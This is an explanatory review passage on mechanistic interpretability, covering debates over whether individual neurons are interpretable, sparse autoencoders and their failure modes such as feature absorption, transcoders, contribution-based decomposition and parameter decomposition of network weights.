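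The pentagon arrangement is worthwhile only if such collisions are rare. When each of the five features is present a tenth of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about 8% of inputs. When each is present half the time, two or more coincide on 81%. The pentagon's advantage is on inputs with a single feature, where its squared error is 0.31² ≈ 0.10 whichever feature is present. A network that reserved its two dimensions for two features would have no error on those two and a squared error of 1 on each of the other three, or 0.6 on average.

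Without the ReLU at the output, every overlap adds to the error, and Elhage and colleagues show that representing more features than there are dimensions is then never worthwhile. The ReLU removes the error from negative overlaps when only one feature is present, and a negative b lets it remove small positive overlaps too. Larger networks have room for many more extra features, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

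The first number in h is hard to interpret on its own. If the first feature points along that number's axis, the number rises for three of the features and falls for the other two, much like a polysemantic neuron. But the individual numbers in h have no special status, because rotating h and undoing the rotation in the next step would not change any output. The same is true of the residual stream. An MLP layer is different because it applies its activation function to each neuron separately, which gives features some reason to line up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues say such a layer has a privileged basis. They expected superposition to work against alignment with neurons, with the balance differing between networks.

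They also warned that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks. They supplied the features themselves, so the experiment shows that superposition can happen, but not that it explains the cat-and-car neuron. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other possible causes. For example, if one neuron computes cat + car and another computes cat − car, both neurons respond to cats and cars, but there are only as many features as neurons, and the features' directions don't overlap. So polysemantic neurons are not in themselves evidence of superposition.

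### Were the famous examples misread?

Cammarata, who now works at the startup Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. If the dog neurons were storing a car feature, some later neuron should recover it from the combination, and Cammarata says that none does. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both. This explanation can be tested in the same way as sleekness, by checking that other things with the V shape activate the neuron and that cats and cars without it do not.

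More broadly, the essay claims that faults in InceptionV1's design made its late layers messy, and that poor tools made them look worse. Cammarata retrained the network with design improvements that later became standard, keeping its size and training data the same. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but in the new version 99–100% were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks were less specific, so that one neuron covered many kinds of car, where a larger network had separate neurons for different cars. If superposition were at work, one would expect the smaller networks to pack more unrelated things into each neuron.

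The size experiment is the strongest part of the case because superposition and Cammarata's account predict different results. But a person or a model still has to judge what is "easy to interpret". The last layer of an image classifier also feeds directly into categories that people chose, so its neurons may be easier to name than those in the middle of a language model. And a cleaner network with a new design can't establish what the neurons of the old one were doing. To find out, Cammarata retrained the original design and followed its least legible neurons. He found that they had grown to cover neighbouring subjects rather than arbitrary ones.

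During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". One researcher calls this pattern recursive generalization. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its responses unrelated, but they are connected by the order in which the neuron learned them.

For language models, Cammarata gives estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Roughly 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. To see what a pole is, we need the kind of neuron that current language models use. Its activation is

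SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(z) = z · σ(z).

g and u are two different weighted sums of the residual stream. SiLU is a smoother version of ReLU, so g works as a gate that lets u through or shuts it off. Since u can be negative, the activation can be too, and the neuron then adds the opposite of its usual direction to the stream. Each sign of the activation is called a pole, so a neuron that does one thing when its activation is positive and something unrelated when it is negative counts as two poles with one job each. The 90% figure therefore does not mean that 90% of neurons have one job.

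MIT Technology Review quoted critics of the essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. According to Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field, which so far understands less than 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models. Cammarata himself said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

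Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. These interests make measurements by outsiders more valuable, though they don't make the results wrong.

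### Predicting a neuron from its description

Potts's complaint about the essay, which called itself a working hypothesis, was reasonable. Three weeks after MIT Technology Review's article, Goodfire published measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The model's MLP layers contain many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

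The researchers ranked the neurons in the chosen experts by strength of activation, kept the top 7.8%, and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss was 2.0 to begin with, this rise would multiply the probability of the correct next token by about e^(−0.058) ≈ 0.94 on a typical token. So weak activations matter little, even together, at least for ordinary text. This is useful because weak activations are the hardest to describe. But it does not show that the strong activations have clear meanings, since a neuron could be active rarely and still respond to unrelated things.

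To find out what the strong activations do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one with a much larger causal effect than the others. They also state that some neurons are polysemantic.

AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test because few random passages mention anything close to what the neuron responds to. If a neuron responds to Colorado, a vague description such as "places in the American West" might do almost as well as an exact one. Distinguishing passages about Colorado from passages about Utah or Wyoming would be much harder.

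The judge can be 95% accurate and still be wrong in most of its positive answers. Suppose the neuron fires in 1 passage out of 100, and the judge is right 95% of the time both on passages where it fires and on passages where it doesn't. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 4,950, so about five out of six positive answers would be wrong.

Two other tests were more demanding. In one, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token, in passages where the neuron was strongly active. The researchers removed the real neuron, put the simulated activations in its place, and found that this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. A vague description would do poorly on this test, because the simulated values have to be about right at particular tokens for the rest of the network to use them. In the other test, the agents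 used descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Success shows that a description captures something that strongly drives the neuron, but the description could still be incomplete.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, congratulates Goodfire on the work but asks whether results like these hold beyond the text used to obtain them. Part of the point of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in unusual situations, and a description based on common text may miss a rare use. Tigges and colleagues themselves report a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

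### Small circuits made of neurons

Neurons had already done well in an independent study by Transluce, first released in November 2025. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a circuit needs more parts when it is built from neurons than from the features of a sparse autoencoder. Earlier comparisons had favoured the features. Arora and colleagues trace much of the gap to those comparisons' use of the MLP layer's output, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons, instead of the neurons' activations. Using the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

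A better method for choosing the neurons, RelP, closed the remaining gap. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves an activation in small steps from its value on one prompt to its value on another, and averages its effect on the answer over those steps. This takes many passes through the network and can be noisy. RelP takes one pass. It holds fixed the parts of the calculation that would otherwise make the effect vary, such as the attention weights, and multiplies the change in each activation by the rate at which the answer then changes with it. RelP is an approximation, so the researchers tested the chosen neurons in the original model.

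The experiment tested subject–verb agreement, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is", in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It used 300 pairs of sentences to rank neurons and 40 others to test the resulting circuit. The score, called faithfulness, was the logit difference between the two verb forms, rescaled like the recovery score in activation patching so that the full model scores 1 and a fully ablated one scores 0. About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 MLP neurons scored almost 1 with everything else set to its average. Ablating those 200 neurons instead brought the score down almost to 0.

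The team also traced how the model answered the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons, from which they selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including neurons for Texas, neurons for producing a capital and neurons for producing "Austin". The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by various amounts. For five groups, this changed the model's top answer in ways that fit their supposed roles, but for the "state" group it did not. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. On a set of 50 similar questions, changing one neuron was often enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

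These interventions are much better evidence than a description alone. But the simple account covers fewer than a tenth of the neurons in the circuit, and the researchers chose those because they were easy to describe. Even some of the 23 seem odd when examined individually. One neuron in the "Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group them.

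### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most descriptions of neurons cover what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what neurons contribute. An MLP neuron always adds the same direction to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, and Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the Jacobian lens to express these directions as words.

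One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in two otherwise unrelated prompts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and the other about the author of the Gospel of John. In both, the neuron adds "John". Its automated description, which is based on what activates it, doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So a model's knowledge can be spread across many neurons and still be readable. Their companion post tests neurons on safety tasks.

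This helpfully corrects how people had been judging neurons, because a neuron with varied inputs may have a consistent output. But the John neuron is still not simple, because predicting when it will add "John" requires knowing about hacking tools and the Gospels, and possibly much else.

### How many neurons does one token need?

Goodfire's ablation result comes from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep active on each token. Seventeen of them were dense models, meaning models that use all their neurons on every token, and six were mixtures of experts. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models also have many more neurons, so the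 number needed rose:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Reading the 286,000 neuron descriptions for a single token would take about 80 hours at one per second. This lends some support to Hilton's objection. Even if each neuron has one clear job, someone could read a list of those jobs and still not understand the model.

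These figures are compatible with Transluce's circuit of 200 neurons because the two studies measured different things. Transluce's circuit has to reproduce the model's preference for one verb form over another, with every other neuron held at its average. The neurons in the larger count have to preserve the model's predictions in general, with the other neurons set to zero. A researcher with a narrow question may therefore have a manageable number of neurons to study, but explaining everything the model does with a token involves too many.

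The count also shows that Goodfire's 7.8% is lower than it would be for the whole layer. Goodfire left untouched a shared expert that is always on, alongside the experts that the router chooses. Once inneratom-ai included the shared expert, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons. When all the active neurons were ranked together, 12% was enough to stay within the same loss. That is still a small share, but it is about 1.5 times the published one.

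Neurons inside experts can also look more selective than they are, because the router sorts tokens before they reach the experts. For example, a neuron that responds to the word "party" in an expert that receives mostly legal text would look like a detector of parties to a contract, and nobody would find out how it responds to birthday parties. inneratom-ai tested this in two mixture-of-experts models by sorting the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, which suggests that much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai did not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the identity of the token, so the result may not apply there.

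*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) found a similar difference using probes limited to a few neurons at a time. Expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models, and the difference grew as the router used a smaller share of the experts. The router's sorting is arguably part of the model, so a neuron that receives only legal text does have a narrower role. But then the explanation has to include the router, and results for expert neurons may make dense models look easier to interpret than they are. Cammarata reports that expert and dense neurons look roughly similar in Goodfire's audits.

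### What counts as one job

Much of the disagreement is about how to count a neuron's roles. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the *Titanic*. It activates most strongly on text about the ship, and more weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines. It also fires in places that seemed unrelated until the researchers noticed that the next word was "boat". Their tool had missed this because it looked only at preceding text. The neuron has one role if we count only strong activations, and several related roles if we include weak ones. With the original tool, it would have seemed to have unrelated roles as well.

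Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on such choices, and doesn't think the exact number matters much. In small samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. The estimate that neurons add two unrelated concepts in 1% of cases also depends on a judgement about which concepts are unrelated. By contrast, the change in loss after an ablation and the faithfulness of a circuit do not depend on how anyone defines a neuron's job. These firmer results support a narrower conclusion, that strong activations account for most of the effect and that small sets of neurons can control some behaviours.

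For the same reason, the rise from 1.7% in 2023 to 90% in 2026 doesn't measure progress. The models studied and the standard of success both changed, and the AI systems writing the descriptions became far more capable. Some of the early pessimism was probably due to poor tools, but we can't tell how much from these two numbers. inneratom-ai has announced a study that will label neurons independently to check the 90% claim.

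### Groups within and between neurons

Even a neuron with a clear role may be too large a component. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split single neurons into several "vocabulary channels" using only the model's weights. Their method rotates a neuron's weights to find directions that correspond strongly to a few words in the vocabulary and hardly at all to the rest. If one neuron contains several such directions, a single description of it may leave out useful detail.

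A single neuron may also be too small a part. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) looks for sets of neurons that are active together. In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, features built from these groups steered the models' behaviour better than sparse autoencoder features did. Related features also shared some combinations of neurons. This bears on the question Cammarata left open, because a neuron's contribution can be readable while the concept a researcher needs appears only in a group, as with the neurons that together produced "Austin".

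*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a less favourable result for neurons in AlexNet, an older image network. It compared them with principal components, the directions along which the network's activations vary most. The most important components accounted for the network's function more completely than the most important neurons did, and people in a user study found them easier to understand. This is weak evidence about Qwen or Llama, because AlexNet differs greatly from current language models. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* tested neurons and learned features in Gemma and Llama models against two requirements, that a basic unit should account accurately for the model's internal activity and remain stable when the text changes. Neither neurons nor learned features fully met both.

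## Can better parts be learned from a network's activations?

A group of neurons that act together in fixed proportions amounts to a direction in activation space. With two neurons, the direction (0.6, 0.8) means activity in both, in a ratio of three to four. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent meaningful properties of their input as directions like this, and the distance along a direction gives the strength of the property. Some directions may line up with single neurons, but most need not. If the hypothesis is right, the list of activations x at one point in the network is roughly a weighted sum:

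x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is the direction of one feature, each f is how active that feature is on the current input, and b is a constant.

Researchers can record x for billions of tokens, but they don't know the feature directions or feature activations in advance. Dictionary learning is the problem of finding both from the recorded x alone. Superposition makes this hard because, when there are more features than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write the same x as a weighted sum of feature directions. Dictionary learning chooses among them by assuming sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active at a time. This is plausible for language, since specific topics such as DNA or the Golden Gate Bridge don't come up in most text.

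### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to reproduce the activations of another network after passing them through a sparse hidden layer:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)
x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first line is the encoder, which subtracts a typical activation b_d, gives each feature a score based on what remains, and sets negative scores to zero. The constants in b_e determine how strong the evidence for a feature must be before it becomes active. The second line is the decoder, which builds the reconstruction x̂ from the active features. The columns of W_d are the feature directions. Researchers also call the SAE's hidden units "features", but further tests are needed to show that they match anything the original network uses.

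Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The squared error penalises lost information. With this term alone, an SAE with enough features could copy x perfectly using meaningless directions. The second term penalises the total feature activation, which pushes most features to zero. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce this penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

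Suppose an input contains one feature with a true activation of c. The loss is (c − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = c − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. For c = 2, a penalty λ of 0.4 gives an activation of 1.8, a penalty of 2 gives 1, and a penalty of 4 or more removes the feature. So a higher penalty leaves fewer active features, which are easier to read, but it loses weak features and underestimates strong ones. This underestimation is called shrinkage.

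Two common variants avoid shrinkage. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k highest scores on each input and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU autoencoder leaves a score unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. With either variant, researchers still have to choose how sparse the result should be, and no theory determines the right level.

### One feature from training to steering

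Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied SAEs to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They chose SAEs over more powerful kinds of dictionary learning partly because those might find features that the network itself cannot access. Their main SAE learned 4,096 features from 8 billion recorded activations.

One of these features is active on text in Arabic script. The researchers labelled it by looking at the passages that activated it, then checked the label with a formula that scores how likely text is to be in that script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 98% when the feature was strongly active and 25% when it was barely active. The feature also missed some Arabic, such as the prefix "al-", where another Arabic feature was active instead.

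This shows only what activates the feature. The SAE was trained without information about what the network does with the activations, so the feature's effect on the output is an independent check. Subtracting the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. For the steering test, the researchers gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest recorded value while the model continued the text. The continuations matched the feature's label.

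No single neuron does the same job as the feature. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and at least 27 neurons contribute noticeably to the feature's direction. On the 14-point scale where the median neuron scored 0, the median range of feature activations scored 12. The sample was small and the rater was one of the researchers, but they did not know which items were features and which were neurons, and features also scored higher in automated ratings. A model with shuffled weights also produced features. Many of these responded to a single token, and Bricken and colleagues could make little sense of the others.

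### Features in Claude and GPT-4

A one-layer model is an easy test because its features affect the output almost directly. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million features in use.

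Their best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers fixed its activation at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Activations that large never occur in normal use, so this result is weak evidence about the feature's normal role.

A feature for errors in computer code provides stronger evidence. It was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also responded to division by zero, so "typo in code" would have been too narrow a label. Fixing the feature at a high value made Claude predict an error message for a correct program. Fixing it at a large negative value made Claude predict the output that a faulty program would have given without the fault. Both results fit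 the label "error in code".

The SAEs were still far from complete. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest SAE. Concepts that appeared more often in the training text were more likely to have their own features. From this pattern, *Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates that a concept seen once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion features in use. Finding all the features in every layer would probably take more computing power than it took to train Claude. However, several features can together represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for New York State would together pick out New York City.

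In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trained inactive features to reconstruct the remaining error. As a result, only 7% of the features were unused.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

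An SAE's reconstruction is never exact. The direct way to find out how much the error matters is to replace the original activations with the reconstruction and let the network carry on. Researchers often report the result as a share of the loss recovered:

recovered = (loss with x set to zero − loss with x̂) / (loss with x set to zero − normal loss).

One way to test a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is to replace a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them, then measure how much of the predictive performance lost by zeroing the activations is recovered. Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% with their main SAE and 94.5% with one that had 131,072 features. OpenAI recovered 98.2% with an SAE trained on GPT-4, but with the reconstruction GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% as much computation.

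Both statements about GPT-4 can be true because setting its residual stream to zero greatly increases the loss. Suppose the normal loss is 2 and zeroing the stream raises it to 12. Recovering 98.2% of that increase leaves a loss of 2.18, and a rise of 0.18 can separate one generation of models from another. The 98.2% also can't be compared with Anthropic's 79%, because Anthropic's researchers zeroed only an MLP layer. Gao and colleagues preferred the comparison with computing power, which is much more informative for anyone who hopes to explain everything a capable model does.

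Adding features to an autoencoder reduces its error, but perhaps never to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of autoencoders of many sizes, and the fit was substantially better when the formula included a term that does not shrink as features are added. That term is about 20% of the variation in GPT-4's activations with 32 active features per token, and about 18% with 128. These figures are extrapolations, and the researchers don't know what the remaining error consists of. It could be noise, or structure that a sparse sum of directions describes badly.

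Dividing activations into SAE features could hide curved structure. Suppose a network places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, which takes two dimensions. An SAE could learn one feature per day and reconstruct every day perfectly. But the list of active features would not show that Monday is next to Tuesday, because that information is in the angles between the feature directions. If the network worked out "two days later" by rotating the circle, this single operation would look like seven unrelated rules. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that models can spread a concept over several SAE features. In such cases, the natural component is the whole group of features.

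### Features that split and features with holes

The features an SAE finds also depend on its size. A larger SAE can split one feature of a smaller SAE into several, which is called feature splitting. For Anthropic's one-layer model, an SAE with 512 features had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. An SAE with 4,096 features had three, and one with 16,384 had many more. For Claude, the smallest SAE had one feature for San Francisco, the middle-sized one had two, and the largest had eleven.

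Splitting a feature can reveal real distinctions. Of the three base64 features, one preferred letters and another preferred digits. The third made no sense until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a small SAE summarises a finer set of features. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to describe the model. It helps less if the aim is to remove a concept, because switching off one of eleven San Francisco features may leave the other ten working.

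Feature absorption does more damage, since it makes a sensible label false in places that are hard to predict. It affects concepts where one implies the other. Every pig is a mammal, so suppose the network represents a pig as m + p, where m is the direction for "mammal" and p, at right angles to it, is the direction for what is special about pigs. Both have length 1. An SAE can describe the pig in two ways:

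| Features | Activations on "pig" | Total penalised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Mammal" and "pig" separately | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| One combined "pig" feature, (m + p)/√2 | √2 | 1.41 |

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct the activation for a pig exactly with separate "mammal" and "pig" features or with one feature that combines them. Training favors the combined feature because it leaves fewer features active. The "mammal" feature then does not activate on pigs, so in effect it means "mammal, except pigs". TopK still favors the combined feature, because it takes one of the k places instead of two. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a feature for words that start with S might respond to 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%. Anyone using that feature as a detector would get no warning about the words it misses.

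The same arithmetic applies to independent properties that sometimes occur together. When an input is both red and a triangle, a "red triangle" feature can represent it with one active feature, while separate "red" and "triangle" features require two. Sparsity is therefore an imperfect proxy for interpretability. At the extreme, an SAE with unlimited features could give every activation its own feature, which would reconstruct each activation using a single feature without explaining any of them.

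### Better scores and better features

For several years, researchers created most new SAE designs to reduce reconstruction error for the same number of active features. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this made the features more useful. They compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures, mostly using Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. For one measure, they moved feature values from, for example, "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan but still gave its language as French. This works only if the SAE has separate features for a city's country and its language.

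Designs that reconstructed activations better did not reliably score better on the other measures. The Matryoshka SAE did best on five of the eight, although it reconstructs slightly worse than its rivals. Its features form nested groups, like Russian dolls, from the first few features up to the full set, and each group has to reconstruct the activation on its own. This discourages absorption. If "mammal" is in the first group and "pig" is not, a "mammal" feature that did not activate on pigs would leave the first group with nothing to represent them. The Matryoshka design's advantage grew with the size of the SAE. Simpler methods still beat SAEs on several of the practical tasks.

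Nobody knows the true features of Gemma, so a benchmark on a real model can't measure what an SAE missed. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial activations built from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, including hierarchies such as pigs within mammals. The linear representation hypothesis holds for these activations by construction, yet none of the five designs tested was perfect. Matryoshka SAEs again found the best features despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit, which picks features one after another, reconstructed the activations well but found poor features. It improved its reconstruction by exploiting accidental overlaps between directions.

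*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a starker mismatch between reconstruction and feature recovery. In a test with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, three designs, including Matryoshka, explained 67–73% of the variation but recovered almost none of the features. TopK recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the test. These activations were much more crowded than those in *SynthSAEBench*, with about one active feature for every 5 dimensions rather than one for every 23. The failure may therefore be due more to crowding than to a general weakness of SAEs, but it shows that good reconstruction doesn't prove the features are good. For Claude, the share of variation explained was at least 65%.

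Newer designs target splitting and absorption directly. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty for inconsistency across samples to BatchTopK, a version of TopK that lets the number of active features vary between inputs. The resulting design had the lowest rates of both faults among the designs that reconstruct well. That comparison leaves out Matryoshka SAEs because of their weaker reconstruction, so the trade-off between reconstruction and these faults remains. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that good performance does not ensure that another training run would find the same features.

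### Imitating a layer

Even a perfect SAE would describe only the state of a network at one point. It could report that "Texas" is active after a certain layer without explaining how the layer worked that out. A transcoder takes on the layer's job. It receives the input x of an MLP layer and has to produce the layer's output y:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)
ŷ = W_d f + b_d, trained so that ŷ ≈ MLP(x) with few active features.

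A transcoder's equations are nearly the same as an SAE's, but a transcoder is trained to predict a layer's output y from the layer's input. Its features therefore have to do the layer's calculation, whereas an SAE trained on y only has to reproduce the y it receives. The transcoder's encoder weights show what in the input turns each feature on, and its decoder weights show what the feature adds to the output. Researchers use these weights to trace influences from one feature to the next and build attribution graphs.

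The two-neuron network described earlier, which outputs 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1, shows both a benefit and a risk of transcoders. An SAE trained on the network's output needs only one feature, for "the answer is 1", which doesn't show how the network computes that answer. A transcoder has to compute the answer from a and b. It could copy the network's method, which counts the inputs that are on and subtracts 2 if both are, or it could use one feature for "a without b" and another for "b without a". On the input (1,1), the network's method needs two active features and the alternative needs none, so a sparsity penalty favours the alternative. The transcoder would then give the right answer on all four inputs by a method the network doesn't use.

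*Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests that many features in large models are spread across layers, because it often makes no difference in training whether layer 17 or layer 18 does a given computation. Separate transcoders for each layer would find fragments of such a feature, or several copies. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the imitated outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones, so one feature can represent computation that the model repeats or spreads over several layers. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of a feature for Michael Jordan in one layer and a feature for sport in another, which combine into a feature for discussion of basketball. Cross-layer transcoders replace only the MLP layers. The attention heads, which move information between words,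 are unchanged and still need to be explained separately.

### What neurons contribute to the answer

Imitation is one way to get from a description of activity to an account of what the activity does. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, take another. Their method, CODEC, keeps the autoencoder but changes what it learns from. Instead of how active each neuron is, it receives an estimate of how much each neuron contributes to a chosen output. The simplest estimate is

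contribution of neuron j = hⱼ × ∂y/∂hⱼ,

the neuron's activation multiplied by the rate at which the output y changes with it. In the two-neuron network, where y = h₁ − 2h₂, the input (1,1) gives activations of 2 and 1. The contributions are 2 and −2, which add up to the correct output of 0. The activations alone give no hint that h₂ works against the answer. A third neuron that is active but has an output weight of zero would contribute nothing, so CODEC would ignore it, whereas an ordinary SAE would spend features on describing it.

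Melander and colleagues ran CODEC on ResNet-50, an image classifier, in four steps:

1. Choose the output to explain, here the logit of the network's top answer.
2. Estimate the contribution of every channel in a layer for 50,000 images. A channel is one detector applied across the whole image. The standard version uses integrated gradients, the stepwise method described earlier, with ten steps.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder on these contributions. Its features, which the researchers call modes, are groups of channels that tend to drive the output together.
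4. Trace each mode back to the pixels through which it acted.

Contributions were sparser than activations in every layer, so fewer channels mattered to an answer than were active. In the middle layers, modes learned from contributions matched image categories better than modes learned from activations. For black widow spiders, removing the 2% of channels identified from the two best-matching modes greatly reduced accuracy on that category but had little effect on the others. Keeping only selected channels produced a network that could recognise black widows but few other categories. Across categories, choosing channels by contribution modes worked better than choosing them by activation modes.

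The difference between activation and contribution modes was clearest in a vision transformer. In the later half of the network, removing the residual-stream dimensions most prominent in a category's activation mode hurt other categories more than the intended one. Activity in those dimensions was a good sign of the category but apparently worked against it, so someone relying on activation alone would probably mistake their role. Removing contribution modes hurt the intended category more than others, though the effect was weaker than in ResNet-50.

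CODEC is, however, less general than an SAE. An SAE describes a layer's activations regardless of how the network later uses them, while CODEC's modes are specific to a chosen output, so choosing a different output can give different parts. The reported modes also use only positive contributions. In the two-neuron network, that would keep h₁'s contribution of 2 on the input (1,1) but drop the −2 that cancels it, so the explanation would omit the contribution that makes the answer right. Melander and colleagues have timed the calculation of contributions on a language model with 5 billion parameters, but have not yet trained the autoencoder that would turn a language model's contributions into modes.

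## Can a network's weights be divided into parts?

CODEC and sparse autoencoders both learn from numbers recorded while a network runs. They can show that the concept "Texas" is active, or that it matters to an answer, but they don't describe the weights and nonlinear steps, such as ReLU, that do the computing. A transcoder comes closer because it learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input, but it uses a wider layer of its own and may compute that output by a different method. Parameter decomposition instead splits the network's own weights into pieces.

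Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, illustrate the idea with a model that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that hold this fact may be scattered over many neurons and several layers. But suppose we write out all the model's weights as one long list, θ. Some other list of the same length, P, would then contain just the part of each weight that serves this fact. Subtracting P from θ should change the output on a prompt about the colour of the sky and leave it alone on a prompt about tax law. The aim is to write the whole model as a sum of such pieces,

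θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C,

with few of them needed for any one input and each as simple as possible. The criteria come from the principle that the shortest description of some data is the best one. Because the pieces have to add up to the weights, it isn't enough for them to behave like the network. The two-neuron network described earlier has a rival that gives the same four answers, and this requirement rules the rival out as a description of it.

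### From estimates to random removal

Braun and colleagues called their first method attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each piece affects the network's output. It then keeps the k pieces with the largest estimates and trains them to reproduce that output without the others.

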